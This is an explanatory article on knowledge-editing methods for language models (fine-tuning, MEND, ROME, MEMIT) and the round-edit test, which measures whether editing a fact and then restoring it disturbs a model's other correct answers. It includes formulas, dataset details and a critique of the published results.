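# Round-edit and multi-label edit tests: does editing a language model change a fact or only the words it produces?

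## What does it mean to edit a fact in a language model?

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing the answer a trained language model gives to a factual question without retraining it. Models need such edits because facts go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. An editing method makes a small, calculated change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The aim is to change one answer and leave everything else the same.

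The round-edit test, from *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), checks what such a change does to the model beyond that one answer. A round edit replaces a correct answer with a false one and then puts the correct one back. Li and colleagues reported that this damaged what they call the model's knowledge structure. They proposed a remedy, the multi-label edit, which writes in several correct answers at once. Their results depend on what counts as a fact inside a model, how each editing method changes the weights, and what the usual scores don't measure.

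### Facts as probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. These probabilities sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

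Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Joe Biden, born in, Pennsylvania). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "Joe Biden was born in", and the model counts as knowing the fact if it gives the object a relatively high probability after that prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, collected 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They counted a fact as known if the model's most likely continuation named the right object before any other capitalised word. The correct object's token had an average probability of only 27.0% across these facts.

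The rest of the probability goes to other continuations, some of which are also correct. For example, Biden was born in Pennsylvania, in Scranton and in America. The answer set, Obj, contains all the correct objects for one subject and relation. These objects share a single probability distribution with wrong answers and with words like "a" that aren't answers, so when one object gains probability, other continuations must lose it.

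An edit, written (s, r, o → o′), is a change to the model meant to replace the object o with o′ for one subject s and relation r. Li and colleagues use the probabilities of the old and new objects to judge whether the edit has happened. This makes the definition of an edit behavioural, since it refers to the model's output after a prompt and leaves open what has changed inside.

### Four ways to change the weights

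Li and colleagues tested four methods that alter a model's weights, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They excluded methods that leave the model unchanged and store corrections separately. Both models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of two weight matrices that processes each token position separately. Each part adds its output to a running vector for that position, called the hidden state.

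Fine-tuning is the simplest method. It computes the loss −log P(o′ | p) for the prompt p and the new object o′, then gradually adjusts the weights of one layer to lower it, stopping early to limit the damage. In the version that Meng and colleagues used as a baseline, only the second MLP matrix of that layer changes, and training stops at a loss of 0.03. At that point the new object has a probability of about 97%, far above the 27.0% for a fact the model had learned in ordinary training. The loss does not include other prompts or other correct answers.

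MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) starts from the same gradient, the direction of change that fine-tuning would follow, and passes it through small trained networks before applying it. What makes this affordable is a fact about gradients. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product δuᵀ of two vectors: u is the input to the layer, and δ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. With vectors of length 10,000, the MEND network handles 20,000 numbers in place of 100 million. It returns altered versions ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

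W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ,

where α is a learned step size. Mitchell and colleagues train these networks on a collection of example edits with a loss of two parts. One part is −log of the probability that the edited model gives the new answer to a related question, typically a rewording. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the outputs before and after the edit on a randomly drawn question. MEND therefore learns to do well on roughly what the standard scores measure. It also learns to edit one particular set of weights. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), it deteriorates as successive edits carry the model away from them, and a round edit consists of two successive edits.

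#### ROME: one fact, one key

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a locate-then-edit method that picks a layer thought to hold the fact, then computes a weight change there. To find the layer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time. The noise cut the correct object's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name helped most in the middle layers, where the average gain peaked at 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

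Meng and colleagues then treat the second matrix of such an MLP, W, as a key–value store. The matrix turns an input vector k, called the key, into an output vector Wk, called the value. The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the model has memorised about it. They assume that training has chosen W to minimise ‖WK − V‖², the total squared error over a large set of keys K and values V. This remains an assumption because nobody has a list of the keys and values that training stored. Under this assumption, an edit takes three steps.

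1. Choose the key. Run the network on short texts that end with the subject's name, and record the vector that enters W at the name's last token. Its average over different random openings is k.

2. Choose the value. By gradient descent, search for a vector v that makes the network predict o′ when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty holds the predictions for the neutral prompt "{subject} is a" close to what they were, so that a tower stays a tower. The weights have not moved yet.

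3. Write the pair in. Find the matrix W′ that keeps ‖W′K − V‖² as small as possible while satisfying W′k = v exactly.

The third step has a closed solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here C = KKᵀ describes which directions the old keys occupy, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 vectors collected while running the model on Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value and the value the layer now gives. After the edit, W′k equals the target value exactly. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

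By the same formula, the layer's output for any other key q shifts by Λ times the number kᵀC⁻¹q. The direction of the shift is always the same, and its size depends on how much q overlaps with k. Keys for unrelated subjects should overlap little with k, but the edit also affects how the model processes the subject's other facts. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier text, so when a prompt opens with "The Eiffel Tower", the key is the same whatever relation follows. An edit to the tower's city therefore introduces the same altered vector when the model is asked about its height or architect. Only the choice of v can keep those answers intact, and the search for v checks only one neutral prompt.

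#### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the scheme to thousands of edits at once. It drops the demand that each new pair fit exactly and minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. The resulting change to one layer's matrix W is

Δ = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

K is now the matrix whose columns are the new keys, one per edit. M holds the values wanted for those keys, and the residual R = M − WK is the difference between those values and what the present weights produce. C again represents the old keys, estimated as a constant λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of inputs, where ᵀ marks a transpose and ⁻¹ an inverse. A large λ protects old associations but weakens new ones, and Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical setting. The combined least-squares problem requires (W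 + Δ)(C + KKᵀ) to equal the old values times the old keys transposed, plus MKᵀ. The original weights already satisfy the old part of this equation, so subtracting it leaves Δ(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ.

For a single edit, ROME moves the layer's output for k by the whole residual, while MEMIT moves it by the fraction a/(1 + a) of the residual, where a = kᵀC⁻¹k. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the two methods share one objective, but ROME imposes the new fact as an equality and MEMIT as a least-squares fit. The softer fit may partly explain why, in tests by Li and colleagues, MEMIT succeeded on only 79.24% of single edits to GPT-2 XL, while ROME succeeded on 99.96%. Both reached 100% on GPT-J, so the softer fit does not necessarily lower the success rate.

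MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a hidden state at the last of these layers that would make the model produce the new object. It then edits the layers in ascending order, recomputing the activations after each step. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that hidden state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. Meng and colleagues exclude any list of edits that gives two different objects for the same subject and relation, which matters for multi-label editing. They count such edits as conflicts, though all of them would be true for a person who attended three schools.

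AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method by Fang and colleagues (2025), protects old keys more strictly than MEMIT. MEMIT penalises disturbance to them, while AlphaEdit projects the weight change onto their null space, the set of changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is the matrix of old keys. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every protected key stays the same. In practice, the protection is approximate because the keys come from a sample and the method ignores directions that they barely use. It also can't cover the edited subject's own key, since a change that preserved that key's output would edit nothing. The other correct answers for that subject and relation depend on the same key.

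### What the usual scores measure

Researchers judge an edit by three scores, which *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines as averages over sets of prompts. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model answers the editing prompt with the new object. Generalisation is the same share over neighbouring prompts, which in earlier work meant rewordings of the editing prompt. Locality, also called specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts whose output stays the same.

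"Gives" has two meanings in this literature. The strict meaning requires the new object to be the model's most likely output. The loose meaning requires only that it be more likely than the old object, so an edit that leaves o′ at 2% and o at 1% passes. The success score of Li and colleagues and the main scores on CounterFact use the loose meaning. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to separate superficial changes of wording from changes to a fact.

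The scores do reveal crude failures. On CounterFact, one-layer fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL scored 100% on the editing prompt and 87.9% on rewordings, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 78.1%. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on the same three tests. Meng, Bau and colleagues argue on their project page that "knowing differs from saying", and treat generalisation and specificity as the two hallmarks of knowing. When they edited attention in the later layers instead of the middle MLPs, the edit worked fairly well on the editing prompt and left other subjects alone, but failed completely on rewordings.

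Even so, a model can pass all three tests, for reliability, generalisation and locality, when only its response to certain prompts has changed. The stock example is an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Suppose a crude filter replaced that edit, raising the probability of "Rome" only when a prompt contains both the tower's name and a word such as "where", "city" or "located". Reliability would be perfect. Generalisation would be nearly perfect, because CounterFact's two rewordings per record come from templates that keep the subject's name and ask for the same relation. Locality would also be perfect, because its ten prompts per record concern other subjects, such as the Louvre. But the model would still place the tower beside the Seine, and its answer to a question about the landmarks of Rome would not change.

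ROME's effects can reach further than those of such a filter. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island's surroundings as including Loch Lomond. But ROME works through a key that any prompt naming the subject will roughly reproduce, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the associations it edits run in one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse therefore need separate edits.

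The locality score also has a gap, because it is measured on other subjects or on randomly drawn questions. Hsueh and colleagues point out that an edit can shift the probabilities among the objects of the same subject and relation without changing the score. The round edit addresses this gap.

### String-level and fact-level change

A string-level change alters which words follow certain prompts, but the model's answers to rewordings, reversed questions and questions about the fact's consequences don't change to match. A fact-level change shows up consistently wherever the model uses the fact. The table applies five checks to the Eiffel Tower edit.

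| Check | Sign of a string-level change | Sign of a fact-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Rome" follows the editing prompt and close variants | "Rome" also follows loose descriptions and other names for the tower |
| Reversed question | A list of Rome's landmarks omits the tower | The tower appears among Rome's landmarks |
| Consequences | Directions to the tower still lead to Paris | Directions lead to Rome, and the country becomes Italy |
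| Other correct answers | "Europe" loses probability although it is still true | "Europe" holds its place, while "France" drops out |
| Recoverability | "Paris" returns once the edit's trace is gone from the weights | No separable trace covers the old answer |

Several of these tests already exist. Hsueh and colleagues list benchmarks that refer to the subject by another name, reverse the relation, or require one further step of inference. The row on other correct answers needs some care, because an edit may rightly remove some of them. For example, if the tower is moved to Rome, "France" should no longer be an answer. The schools a person attended are a clearer case, since changing one doesn't imply any change to the others. A round edit is clearer still, because restoring the original answer should restore everything else.

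Recoverability is the most ambiguous of the five. Anyone with a copy of the weight change can subtract it and restore the model exactly, whatever the edit did, so recovery is informative only when it uses the edited model alone. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Youssef and colleagues that edits concentrate in the largest components of the edited matrix, and that removing those components can cancel the edit and move the output back towards that of the original model. This suggests that the edited model still contains the old answer. It doesn't show how widely the model uses the new answer while the edit is in place, and an edit could pass every other check and still be completely removable.

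A fair comparison also needs a baseline, because unedited models fail some of these checks on facts they learned in training. Meng and colleagues note that models' answers vary with the phrasing of a question, and Li and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT may fail on reversed edits because models are generally weak at reversing relations. If a model cannot reverse an ordinary fact, its failure to reverse an edited one is weak evidence that the edit was superficial. It is more useful to test whether the model does worse on an edited fact than on an unedited fact of the same kind.

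These are working criteria, and there is no agreed threshold at which a change in the words a model produces counts as a change in a fact. An edit may hold when the question is reworded but fail to change the answers that should follow from the new fact, or it may change those answers but displace other correct ones.

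## How does the round-edit test work?

A round edit applies two edits in a row to the same subject and relation, and the second is meant to cancel the first. Li and colleagues write it as

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o\*)

e₂ = (s, r, o\* → o₁)

where o₁ is the target object, a correct answer, and o\* is the intermediate object, a false answer from outside the answer set. Suppose e₁ moves Joe Biden's birthplace from Pennsylvania to Florida. Then e₂ moves it back from Florida to Pennsylvania, with the same editing method, starting from the weights that e₁ left behind. Nobody reloads a saved copy of the model or subtracts the first weight change. The return trip is a re-edit, an ordinary edit that happens to aim at the earlier answer.

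Li and colleagues expect the model after e₂ to be consistent with the original "or even perform better". To check this, they compare the probabilities of all the correct answers in the original and twice-edited models.

### Why two edits, and why several answers?

After a single edit, there are no known correct probabilities to compare the model's with. If the edit says Biden came from Florida, "Scranton" should lose probability and "America" should keep its probability, but nobody can say how probable "America" should be relative to "Florida". A round edit restores the original fact, so the original model's probabilities can serve as the reference. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for the design.

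The test also needs questions with more than one correct answer. If Pennsylvania were the only correct answer, we would only need to check that the model gives "Pennsylvania" again. The other correct answers are useful because neither edit involves them, so any change in their probabilities is a side effect of a kind the usual locality score misses.

Li and colleagues expect such side effects because e₂ gives only one of several correct answers. Training on unbalanced data makes a model prefer some outputs to others, and they regard this kind of edit as an extremely unbalanced update.

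ROME's update formula shows why the return isn't automatic. The edit e₁ sets the layer's output for the subject's key k to a value v₁ that makes the model produce "Florida". The edit e₂ then sets it to a value v₂ that makes the model produce "Pennsylvania". The key stays the same throughout, because ROME alters only the matrix W, and k is the input to W. Adding the two weight changes gives

W″ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v₂ − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

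The value v₁ has dropped out. The round edit restores the original weights only if v₂ equals Wk, the value from ordinary training. But the search for v₂ looks for any vector that makes "Pennsylvania" probable. It has no term for the old value or for the words "Scranton" and "America". The false answer can still affect v₂ indirectly, because the search runs in a model that e₁ has altered. Apart from that effect, a round edit with ROME amounts to writing "Pennsylvania" once into a model that already gave that answer.

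The stopping rule in fine-tuning causes a similar problem. If training continues until the target object has a probability of about 97%, all other continuations share the remaining 3%. If "Scranton" and "America" started with a combined probability of 10%, at least one of them must become less likely.

So the damage could come from the false edit or from writing one correct answer with high confidence. An edit from o₁ to o₁, with no false answer in between, would separate these two causes. The round-edit test has no such control, so a bad score alone doesn't show that the false edit did lasting harm.

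### Building the RoundEdit dataset

Li and colleagues built their test set, RoundEdit, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They hand-picked some 1-to-n relations, which can link one subject to several objects, and queried Wikidata for 5,000 subject-relation pairs and the correct objects for each. They kept n below 10 and dropped samples with numerical descriptions. They then ran each language model on the pairs and filtered the pairs by the model's output probabilities, so the items for GPT-2 XL may differ from those for GPT-J. The dataset has two splits, Easy and Hard, with 2,500 items each.

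The counts are hard to reconcile. Two splits of 2,500 make 5,000 items, so the filter would have removed nothing, unless the 5,000 pairs are a count per relation or the splits share pairs. Li and colleagues also don't state how probable an answer had to be to pass the filter. The threshold matters for obscure answers. If a small model gives a correct answer a probability of one in a million, a fall to half of that will count against the edit, though no user would notice it.

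For each relation, they wrote an editing prompt, had GPT-4 produce 20 rewordings and kept the best ten. They averaged their results over the editing prompt and the rewordings to guard against effects that depend on one phrasing, but all the prompts for an item are versions of the same question about the same subject.

Li and colleagues show one item from each split, one about James J. Lovelace, a general in the United States Army, and the other about Uri Avnery, an Israeli journalist and peace activist.

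| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "James J. Lovelace was educated at" | "Uri Avnery received award(s), such as" |
| Target object | United States Army Command and General Staff College | Sokolov Award |
| Intermediate object | Cranbrook Educational Community | Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic |
| Other correct answers | United States Military Academy; Indiana University; Salve Regina University; Naval War College | Right Livelihood Award; Blue Planet Award; Carl von Ossietzky Prize; Bruno Kreisky Award for Services to Human Rights |

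The splits differ in how close the intermediate object is in meaning to the correct answers. Li and colleagues reason that when ROME ties an object to a subject, it also ties related words to that subject. They call these related words the migration range. Cranbrook is a group of schools in Michigan, so an edit towards it may also raise the probability of other places where people study. Avnery's intermediate object, a Mongolian state honour, is also an award but has little in common with prizes for journalism or human rights, so an edit towards it should raise their probability less. Li and colleagues therefore expected more distortion in the Hard split, and their distortion measure was higher there for all four editing methods.

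Their appendix describes the split differently. It says they measured how closely the correct answers are related to one another, but it doesn't name the measure. The closeness of Cranbrook to Lovelace's real schools could matter for e₁, and the closeness of those schools to one another could matter for e₂, because an edit towards one of them may also make similar ones more likely. With ROME, e₂ alone determines the layer's final output for the subject's key, so closeness among the correct answers is probably the stronger influence. The gap between Easy and Hard may therefore reflect how similar a person's schools or awards are to one another more than how far the false answer was from them.

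### Three measures of damage

All the measures start from p(o | s, r), the probability of the object o after a prompt giving the subject s and relation r. Li and colleagues based these measures on teacher forcing, which feeds a given text into the model token by token and records the probability of each next token in that text, even if the model would have generated a different one.

This makes the scores depend partly on wording. In the Lovelace item, the target object and the United States Military Academy begin with the same two words. An edit towards the target makes "United States" more likely, which raises the academy's score, but it also makes "Army" more likely than "Military" as the next word, which lowers it. Indiana University's score doesn't get the same increase, though all three have the same relation to Lovelace.

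Distortion, D, measures how far the correct answers' shares have moved. First, divide each probability by the sum over the answer set, so that the shares add up to one. Call the shares P in the original model and Q after the round edit, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q:

D = ½ Σ P(o) ln(P(o)/M(o)) + ½ Σ Q(o) ln(Q(o)/M(o)),

where both sums run over the answer set. D is zero when the shares haven't changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and D cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Li and colleagues don't state which logarithm they use or how they scale the result. Their published values run from about 2 to 16, so they must have multiplied by something, most likely 100.

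The Ignore Rate (IR) is the share of correct answers, excluding the target object, that have a lower probability in the twice-edited model than in the original. The printed formula is a plain sum over these answers, but the published percentages only make sense if Li and colleagues divided by the number of answers. Unlike D, IR uses the raw probabilities.

The Failure Rate (FR) is the share of cases in which IR is above 0.5, so a case in which exactly half of the other answers lost probability is not a failure. Hsueh and colleagues reused these measures in tests on GPT-J and interpreted FR the same way, as the proportion of cases where the model overlooks more than half of the objects.

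Li and colleagues also report their success score, averaged over the two edits. It measures whether the edits worked but doesn't cover the other answers.

#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The original model gives the target object, "Pennsylvania", a probability of 0.10, "Scranton" 0.06 and "America" 0.04. The table shows three possible results of a round edit.

| | Original | Case A | Case B | Case C |
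|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Scranton | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| America | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| IR | | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure? | | No | No | Yes |
| D, in nats | | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0 |

In case A, "Scranton" has lost probability and "America" has gained some, so IR is 0.5 and the case is not a failure. Dividing the probabilities by their sums gives shares that were originally 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and are now about 0.88, 0.04 and 0.07. The averages of the original and new shares are 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14. The original shares diverge from these averages by 0.081 nats and the new shares by 0.110. D is half the total, or 0.095.

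In case B, the probabilities of the other two answers have not changed. The extra probability for "Pennsylvania" came from wrong or irrelevant continuations, so the model is now more likely to answer correctly. IR is zero, but D is 0.076, four-fifths of its value in case A, because the rise of "Pennsylvania" has shrunk the shares of the other two. Case B meets the stated expectation that the model should match the original or improve on it, but D counts the improvement as distortion.

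In case C, by contrast, every correct answer has lost half its probability to wrong answers. The shares are the same as before, so D is zero, but IR is 1 and the case is a failure. D can therefore be high without any loss and low when every correct answer has lost probability. Telling these cases apart requires the raw probabilities from before and after the edits.

A different weakness of IR is that it ignores the size of a fall. A drop from 0.06 to 0.0599 counts as much as a drop to zero. IR is 0% only if every other answer returns exactly to its original value or rises. Suppose an edit only nudged each of the other answers slightly up or down, independently and with equal chances. IR would then average 50%. FR would average 25% for items with two other correct answers, about 31% for items with four, and 50% whenever the number of other answers is odd. Evidence of systematic loss therefore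 has to come from an IR well above 50%, or from the size of the falls.

These measures also define "knowledge structure" narrowly, as the probabilities of certain names after certain prompts. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand how knowledge is structured in language models.

### One fact in several strings, or several facts?

The three birthplaces in the Biden example are nested answers. They describe one event at different levels of detail, and anyone who knows that Biden was born in Scranton can work out the state and country from geography. Lovelace's five schools are list answers. Each is a separate fact, and nobody could infer from his attending the Naval War College that he also attended Indiana University.

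*InFact* (2025), a paper on making models' answers more informative, includes an example of each kind. The correct answers for Luke Prokopec's birthplace are Blackwood, Caerphilly County Borough, Wales and the United Kingdom, and a more specific answer is better. Voice Media Group's newspapers appear in Houston, Dallas, Palm Beach, Phoenix and Denver, and an answer is better if it names more of these cities.

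Nested answers are easy to produce in large numbers. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) used a language model to add coarser answers to an existing set of factual questions. For example, the original answer for Fiona Lewis's birthplace was Westcliff-on-Sea, and the model added Essex and England. About 60% of the questions then had three correct answers. A manual check of 124 questions found that all the added answers were factually correct.

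When the possible answers are nested, the meaning of a drop in probability depends on the level of the answer. Suppose a round edit raises "Pennsylvania" and lowers "America". The model is now less likely to answer with the country, but this doesn't weaken its support for an American birthplace, since Pennsylvania is in America. A drop in "Scranton" could be more serious, because the state doesn't identify the city. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) arranges the birth and death places of famous people as city, region, country and continent for a related reason, to separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of precise details. Even so, a lower probability for "Scranton" after "Joe Biden was born in" may only mean that the model is now more likely to name the state, which could be tested by asking for the city.

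Li and colleagues open their paper with a nested example. They report that after a round edit the model was much less able to give "Scranton" and "America" when asked where Biden was born. But birthplaces are unlikely to be common in their dataset, RoundEdit, because it was built by searching for relations with several objects. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* lists place of birth as a property that generally has only one value. According to the property's description, reproduced in CityGraph's *place of birth (P19)*, that value should be the most specific location known, such as a city instead of a country. Wikidata would therefore normally record only Scranton, and the search would miss it. The two RoundEdit items printed in the paper are both lists, and the dataset mostly measures competition between separate facts rather than the shift between levels of detail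 in the Biden example.

The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since a list of someone's schools may include both a university and its law school. For most list answers, though, a real loss would be worse than in the Biden case. If a model no longer associates Avnery with the Right Livelihood Award, it can't recover that fact from his other prizes.

It is harder to say whether a fall in probability amounts to such a loss. After the prompt "Uri Avnery received award(s), such as", an award's probability is the probability that the model names it first. Only one award can come first, so if the model comes to name the Sokolov Award first most of the time, it must name the others first less often, though it may still list them later.

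Research on how models produce lists makes this a realistic possibility. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied questions such as which cities a country has. They found that the model first recalls all the answers together and then suppresses those it has already given. Attention carries information about the subject forward, and the MLPs promote the answers. Attention to the earlier answers then suppresses them, and the MLPs strengthen this suppression.

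An edit could interfere with this process in two ways. It could weaken the promotion of the other awards so that they never appear. This is a real risk because ROME and MEMIT alter MLPs. Or it could promote the Sokolov Award so strongly that it always comes first, and suppressing it afterward would then let the others appear. The probabilities after the opening prompt might look the same in both cases. A model that named the Sokolov Award first every time and then listed the other four correctly could still have an Ignore Rate of 100%.

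## What did the round-edit experiments find, and what do the numbers show?

Li and colleagues found that a round edit usually leaves the other correct answers less probable than they were in the original model. The table gives their results for four methods that change a model's weights. Better methods have higher Success and lower Distortion (D), Ignore Rate (IR, the share of other correct answers that lost probability) and Failure Rate (FR, the share of cases in which more than half of those answers lost probability).

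| Model and method | Success, Easy | Success, Hard | D, Easy | D, Hard | IR, Easy | IR, Hard | FR, Easy | FR, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 89.50 | 90.06 | 6.47 | 11.38 | 74.47 | 80.83 | 72.24 | 80.82 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 78.22 | 80.50 | 6.48 | 9.73 | 87.86 | 90.56 | 86.88 | 89.36 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.82 | 99.86 | 7.78 | 14.86 | 67.41 | 74.38 | 64.60 | 73.68 |
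| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 86.44 | 88.12 | 5.94 | 10.29 | 49.98 | 53.38 | 45.36 | 50.12 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.96 | 100.0 | 9.59 | 16.12 | 96.43 | 97.48 | 96.56 | 97.32 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 99.44 | 99.12 | 8.55 | 14.35 | 90.96 | 87.64 | 90.68 | 86.56 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.66 | 99.80 | 6.91 | 13.95 | 67.35 | 78.98 | 65.56 | 77.60 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.52 | 99.72 | 6.44 | 13.50 | 56.91 | 72.03 | 53.52 | 70.44 |

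The comparison is cleaner on GPT-J, where all four methods succeeded on more than 99% of edits. Fine-tuning lowered the probability of nearly all the other correct answers in both splits. ROME did so for about two-thirds of them in the Easy split and almost four-fifths in the Hard split. MEMIT lowered the fewest, but still 72% in the Hard split. FR is within five points of IR in every row, so it adds little.

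In the formula that Li and colleagues print, an edit succeeds if it raises the probability of its new object at all, which is easier than making that object more probable than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, about a fifth of MEND's edits and an eighth of MEMIT's still failed this test, so some of the scores for these two methods come from failed edits.

### The gap between methods and between splits

Li and colleagues see the lower IR and FR of ROME and MEMIT as a sign that these methods disturb the model's knowledge structure less than fine-tuning and MEND do. They also compare the Easy and Hard splits. On GPT-J, IR is higher on Hard than on Easy by 11.6 points for ROME and 15.1 for MEMIT, but by only 1.1 for fine-tuning, and it is 3.3 points lower for MEND. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT transfer an edit to objects with related meanings, so the edit damages other correct answers less when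 they resemble the edited ones.

The comparison between splits is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning had already lowered 96.43% of the other answers in the Easy split, so its IR could rise by at most 3.6 points. D had more room to rise, and it did for every method: by about 68% for fine-tuning and MEND on GPT-J, and by 102% for ROME and 110% for MEMIT. ROME and MEMIT are therefore still somewhat more sensitive to the split. On GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning is well below the ceiling, its IR rises by 6.4 points, close to ROME's 7.0 and above MEMIT's 3.4.

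The measures also rank the methods differently. On GPT-2 XL, ROME has the highest D of the four methods in both splits, but a lower IR than fine-tuning or MEND. This would happen if ROME raised the target object's probability a lot, which increases D, but lowered the probability of fewer other answers.

### How much of this could be noise?

IR counts falls of any size, so small undirected changes alone would put it near 50%. MEMIT's score on GPT-2 XL in the Easy split is 49.98%. Li and colleagues report no noise baseline and do not discuss this objection. They also write that even ROME and MEMIT affect more than half of the correct answers and cases in the Easy split, but both figures for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL are below half.

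The row is therefore no evidence that a MEMIT round edit systematically weakens other correct answers in GPT-2 XL. The edit still may not be safe, because the row counts rises and falls without measuring their size, and some of the losses could be large.

Noise can't explain most of the scores in the table. Each split has 2,500 items, and each item's IR is between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average is at most one percentage point if the items are independent. MEMIT's 53.38% in the Hard split is probably really above 50%, though only slightly. Scores of 67% or 97% are much too far from 50% to be due to chance, but all of the falls behind these scores could still be tiny.

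A stricter measure would count an answer as lost only when the model stops giving it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses such a measure for facts linked to an edited one. It samples up to 30 facts at each distance from the edit, from one to five links away, and keeps those that the model answered correctly before the edit. The Flip Rate is the share of these that the model gets wrong after the edit when asked the same question in the same words. The paper also uses 50 unrelated questions to check that the model hasn't broken down in general. For Uri Avnery's prizes, the equivalent would be to ask for the whole list before and after the round edit and count the prizes missing from the second list.

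### Competition for probability

An answer can also lose probability because another answer has gained it. Suppose an edit raises the target object from t to t′ and changes nothing else, so that all other continuations keep their proportions to one another. Each of them is then multiplied by

(1 − t′) / (1 − t).

If the target goes from 0.1 to 0.9, this factor is one ninth. Every other correct answer loses 89% of its probability, so IR and FR are both 100%. D is also large, at 0.19 nats with the invented Biden probabilities used earlier (0.10 for "Pennsylvania", 0.06 for "Scranton" and 0.04 for "America"). That is 19 on the scale Li and colleagues appear to use, which is above the highest value in their table, 16.12.

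But the model in this example has lost no knowledge. "Scranton" is still one and a half times as probable as "America", and both are still more probable than wrong answers such as "Florida". Li and colleagues don't separate this effect from a loss of knowledge, nor does the survey by Hsueh and colleagues. This objection follows from the definitions alone.

The fine-tuning results fit this account well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned without limiting the size of the weight change, and the default stopping point leaves the target's probability at about 97%. If a target started at 27%, the average for known facts in GPT-2 XL, the combined probability of all other continuations would fall from 73% to 3%. Another answer would need a strong boost to end up more probable than it began, and on GPT-J only about 3% of them did.

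Competition between answers explains ROME's results less well. If the edit had only raised the target, every other answer would have fallen, but about a third of them rose in the Easy split. The cause could be the spread to related objects that Li and colleagues propose, or shared wording, as when two of James J. Lovelace's schools begin with "United States". Competition alone would not produce these gains, so they still give some support to Li and colleagues' claim that ROME differs in kind from fine-tuning.

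#### Round edits that leave the weights alone

Hsueh and colleagues ran round edits on GPT-J with two methods that don't change its weights. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with demonstrations of how to use it. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them, in which case a separate model answers. The other rows of their table repeat the GPT-J figures for the Hard split, so the new runs presumably used that split too.

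| Method on GPT-J | Changes weights? | Success | D | IR | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Yes | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 | 70.44 |
| IKE | No | 100.0 | 13.43 | 73.53 | 73.00 |
| SERAC | No | 50.14 | 3.78 | 99.62 | 99.64 |

IKE's scores are almost the same as MEMIT's, but IKE only adds text to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting that text restores the original probabilities exactly. A distortion score of this size can therefore occur without any damage to what the weights store. MEMIT's edit isn't necessarily as harmless, because its weight change affects every later prompt and two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

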